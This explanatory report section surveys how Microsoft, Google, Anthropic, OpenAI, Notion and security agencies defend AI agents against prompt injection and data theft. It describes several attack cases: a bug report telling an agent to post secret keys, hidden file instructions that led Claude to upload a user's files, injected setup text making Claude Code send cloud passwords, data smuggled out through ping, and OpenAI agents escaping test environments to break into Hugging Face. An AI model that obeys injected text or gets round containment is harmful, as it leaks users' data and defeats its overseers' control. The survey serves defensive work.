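Most of the designs described so far exist only as research prototypes. Commercial assistants mainly limit which files, websites and tools an agent can reach. Microsoft has also begun to release labels that follow data, and it offers Copilot Tuning, which separates training data by permission.

### Microsoft's labels

In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) calls the feature experimental, and developers have to switch it on. In the post's example, an agent sorts bug reports on GitHub, and an attacker submits a report telling it to read a file of secret keys and post the contents as a public comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file, but then marks the whole run as private and blocks the comment. Developers can choose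 whether a blocked call returns an error or is sent to a person for approval.

This version is simpler than the research design. Its three levels of confidentiality could stop Alice's assistant from publishing the salary file, but it has no lists of permitted readers, so it could not distinguish Bob, who may not read the file, from a colleague in personnel who may.

Microsoft's pages give different defaults for data that a developer forgets to label. The May post says that the software treats the data as trusted and public, while the documentation gives untrusted and public as the default. The documented default stops unlabelled text from authorising a sensitive action, but it does not protect secrets. If nobody labels the tool that reads the salary file, the salaries count as public.

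Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes prototypes that do use reader lists, so they could distinguish Bob from the colleague in personnel. They rely on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and pass labels in fields that other software can ignore. Microsoft has published an open-source gateway that supports selected tools from the company's mail and chat servers.

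GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, also tracks labels if the user turns on an experimental flag, but it enforces policies only for selected tools from GitHub's own server. That server marks everything from a public code repository as untrusted and everything from a private one as trusted. The trusted label would be wrong if an employee had pasted an outsider's bug report into a private repository.

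### Chrome's critic

Google's Chrome browser has an agent that can move between websites, click and type. Its planning model reads web pages, unlike the privileged model in Willison's pattern. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that reviews each action the planner proposes. The critic receives information about the action but not the page, so text on a web page cannot reach it directly. If the critic rejects an action, the planner has to try something else.

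Parker names the dual-model pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations, but Chrome isolates the checker rather than the planner. An injection can still take over the planner, and the checker then has to detect that the proposed action does not serve the user's request. If the user asked to pay an invoice, a payment to a fraudster's account could be hard to detect.

Chrome also restricts which sites the agent can use for a task. The full design keeps one list of sites that the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also act. A model related to the critic decides which new sites are relevant, and the browser enforces the lists. The first version tracked only the sites where the agent may act. A fixed check also limits web addresses written by the model to known public ones, which makes it harder to hide a secret in an address.

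In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) describes the same critic and site limits for Chrome's auto browse feature, and says that an agent cannot reach data that the employee it acts for is not authorised to see. Neither post gives an attack success rate, but Google offers up to $20,000 to anyone who demonstrates a breach of these boundaries.

### Anthropic's containers

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the company contains its agents mostly by limiting the environment in which they run. On claude.ai, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's own files. Claude Code, which works on a programmer's computer, has a sandbox that lets it read files but write only inside the project folder, and that blocks network access by default. Claude Cowork, for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated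 computer) that can access only the folders the user has selected.

These limits don't separate an outsider's text from private files that the agent can already reach. Anthropic describes an attack on Cowork in which a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. Cowork's network filter allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. Anthropic then added a check that accepts only requests carrying the session token of the user's Cowork virtual machine.

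In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions but asked Claude to send cloud passwords to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Designs that trust whatever the user types would have the same weakness. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would stop such an attack.

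### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presents an optional setting that lets users give up features in exchange for protection. OpenAI offered it first to organisations and has offered it to personal accounts since June. The setting disables or limits live web access, images in answers, Agent Mode and live connections to other apps. Browsing uses stored copies of pages, so no live request can carry data to an attacker's server. Together, these limits remove most of the external communication an attacker needs to steal data.

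The mode does not stop injections from reaching the model. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's help page as saying that an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file could still affect an answer's accuracy. Administrators can also allow particular apps, and OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that letting an app write data is riskier than letting it read, since an attacker might see what it writes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reports that the setting does not change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users* quotes OpenAI as saying the mode "does not guarantee" that no data will escape.

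Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI's own description supports this. OpenAI labels features such as network access in Codex "Elevated Risk" and says the industry has not fully addressed the risks. Outside Lockdown Mode, OpenAI also has a safeguard for links, but it aims only to stop an agent from leaking user data through a web address it fetches.

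### Other agents

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 128 papers and examined six open-source agents in versions from about late 2025. None of the six agents tracked where data came from or where it could go.

| Agent | Examples of what it limits |
|---|---|
| Codex | Runs commands in a sandbox with no network, and asks the user before leaving it |
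| Gemini CLI | Asks before running any command not on an approved list. The user has to set up a container separately |
| OpenHands | Gives separate agents different tools, and asks about actions the model rates as high-risk |
| Browser Use | Replaces secrets with placeholders before sending text to model providers or untrusted sites |
| Nanobrowser | Gives the planner and the agent that navigates pages different permissions |
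| Skyvern | Hides one-time passwords from the model and restores them only in the login form |

Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, has described a design closer to the research prototypes. Its security chief presented this design, Causal Isolation Architecture, in a USENIX talk. Tsao explains in *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta* that it puts access to private data, untrusted text and outside communication in separate components. Only restricted types of data pass between them, and a judge decides how much guidance drawn from private data to release, depending on who is asking and how sensitive the source is.

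In Notion's tests with OpenAI and Anthropic models, the design leaked nothing and scored 83% to 100% on utility, while single agents leaked private facts. Tsao calls the tests "bounded", and the finding of no leaks covers only the results that Notion judged eligible to support a claim. The abstract describes a demonstration, and it is unclear from the abstract whether Notion's product uses the design.

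### Official and expert guidance

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published some of the most direct advice. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director there, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special access that someone with less access tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C argues that nobody can fully fix a language model. Developers should therefore assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can, and should use ordinary software to limit the model's actions. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use of a language model.

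The same post recommends a rule that came from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Alice's assistant would lose access to the salary file and the mail tool as soon as it opened the outsider's email. David C also suggests logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts and the early failures could reveal the attack.

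*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, also recommends limiting what an agent can reach. For higher-risk uses, it suggests that no agent should meet all three of Willison's conditions for theft. But it says fixed controls alone may not balance security with usefulness, so developers may also need classifiers and other model-based checks. For the underlying infrastructure, it points to existing frameworks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), while noting that earlier frameworks were not built for the new risks agents bring.

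The guidance by specialists from Amazon and the SANS Institute puts the main control at the tool call. Help Net Security reports that it recommends refusing every call that no policy allows, and names two existing policy engines, Cedar and Open Policy Agent, that could check calls. It also recommends that a person approve high-impact actions, regardless of the system's confidence. OWASP's page on data disclosure recommends removing sensitive data before training and giving each user or process only the access it needs.

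All of this advice favours limiting access, and most of it assumes that some injections will succeed, but none of it makes a particular architecture the standard. David C links to CaMeL and to the six design patterns of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues as useful research, and the Frontier Model Forum describes CaMeL as one promising pattern among several layers. The SANS guidance specifies where to check a call, but its recommendation would fit Progent, FIDES or a hand-written list of rules.

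### Writing the rules

Someone has to write the policy that a reference monitor enforces. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares agents with phone apps. An Android app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent gets a new job with each request, and the permissions it needs may change during the job.

Systems such as Progent have a model write the policy, but nobody can yet guarantee that the policy matches what the user meant. The paper proposes that the written request and the formal policy should allow and forbid the same actions in every situation the agent could reach. Software cannot fully check this, because requests can contain words with no fixed definition, such as "sensitive" in "don't share anything sensitive". Any automatic check would also have to interpret the request, so it would sometimes be wrong.

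Even a clear policy can fail when its enforcement doesn't check everything the policy covers. Claude Code once required approval for many commands that could send data out, but allowed "ping", which tests whether another computer can be reached. An injection could make it ping an address containing a secret, and the routine lookup of that address passed the secret to the attacker. Kim and colleagues found that AutoGPT, a popular open-source agent, checked only the first word of each command, so an attacker could put a forbidden command after a permitted one on the same line.

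Labels also take work, because for each tool added to Microsoft's gateway, a developer has to describe the format of its results, write a function that passes labels from inputs to results, and write or choose a policy. Microsoft suggests inferring labels from the short descriptions that tools already provide, which indicate, for example, whether a tool is read-only. That would save effort, but an incorrect description would produce an incorrect label.

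Companies would be building this separation on access permissions that are often already poor. Kim and colleagues say that complicated settings lead even technical users to grant too much access. Few organisations seem ready to adopt more rules. Help Net Security cites a McKinsey estimate that 80% of organisations have adopted AI but only 10% have governance for it.

### Approvals, cost and missing tests

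Claude Code originally asked for permission before writing files, running commands or using the network. Anthropic's records show that users approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention as requests accumulated. The high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests were probably legitimate. Anthropic's sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions inside it. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often.

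Isolation also causes practical problems. Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside its virtual machine, and any failure during startup made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside, which it says had minimal effect on security. Companies' security software also could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so Anthropic provides event logs that administrators can read afterwards. In Microsoft's FIDES, hiding untrusted text requires a second model call and working from summaries.

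Buyers cannot easily judge whether the added security justifies these drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum says that many agent security problems lack standard benchmarks or methods for adversarial testing. Anthropic reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The benchmark measures how well the model resists injection, so it would not have revealed the flaw in Cowork's network filter. Notion's zero comes from its own tests. Without a common test, a buyer cannot tell whether Chrome's critic protects better than Microsoft's labels, or how well either would withstand an attacker who knows the design.

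### Will outside limits settle the matter?

Optimists think that ordinary software can contain prompt injection even if no model ever resists it reliably. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, examined eleven attacks on real products. In each one, information reached somewhere it should not have. The researchers expect that separating instructions from data, restricting access and tracking information flow would together prevent a large share of such attacks, once they have solved the remaining problems with each.

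David C doubts that prompt injection will become rare the way SQL injection did, because models have nothing like the parameterised query. He recalls that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and became rare after a decade of breaches pushed developers towards safer defaults. The optimists' case does not require an equivalent of the parameterised query, since a monitor can block a theft even after an injection has succeeded against the model.

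A capable agent might also find a way around the monitor. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in supposedly separate test environments used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate and reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face. The systems researchers blame the way the limits were built, since the package service could make unauthorised requests on the agents' behalf. Their diagnosis is fair, but Cowork's filter and Copilot's image links failed in much the same way, through a permitted service that could do more than its designers had considered. The researchers acknowledge that containment is difficult when it depends on large, general-purpose services.

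Pessimists think that limits strict enough to work would leave little of a general-purpose agent. According to The Record, whoever proposed dropping an agent's privileges acknowledged that this would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Lockdown Mode, for example, turns off Agent Mode altogether. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said that Lockdown Mode is "not meant for everyone" and is worthwhile for people at higher risk. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams, which nobody expects to eliminate. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people.

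Much of the disagreement is about how often outside text must determine what an agent does. Parameterised queries have few drawbacks because a programmer knows the structure of each query in advance. A fixed plan also has few drawbacks when the steps are known in advance, but it does not suit an agent that works through a to-do list or learns to use a new program from its online manual. Costa and colleagues found that such tasks were a minority in AgentDojo, but the benchmark's simple office requests may not represent the long projects that people now give to agents.

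*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that proof of origin could help with these tasks. If a manual carried its publisher's digital signature, a policy might let the agent follow it while treating other web pages as untrusted. The researchers caution that a signature shows where a text came from, but not that the text is safe. Alice's assistant could check that she wrote an item on her list, but she may have copied the payment details from the outsider's email.
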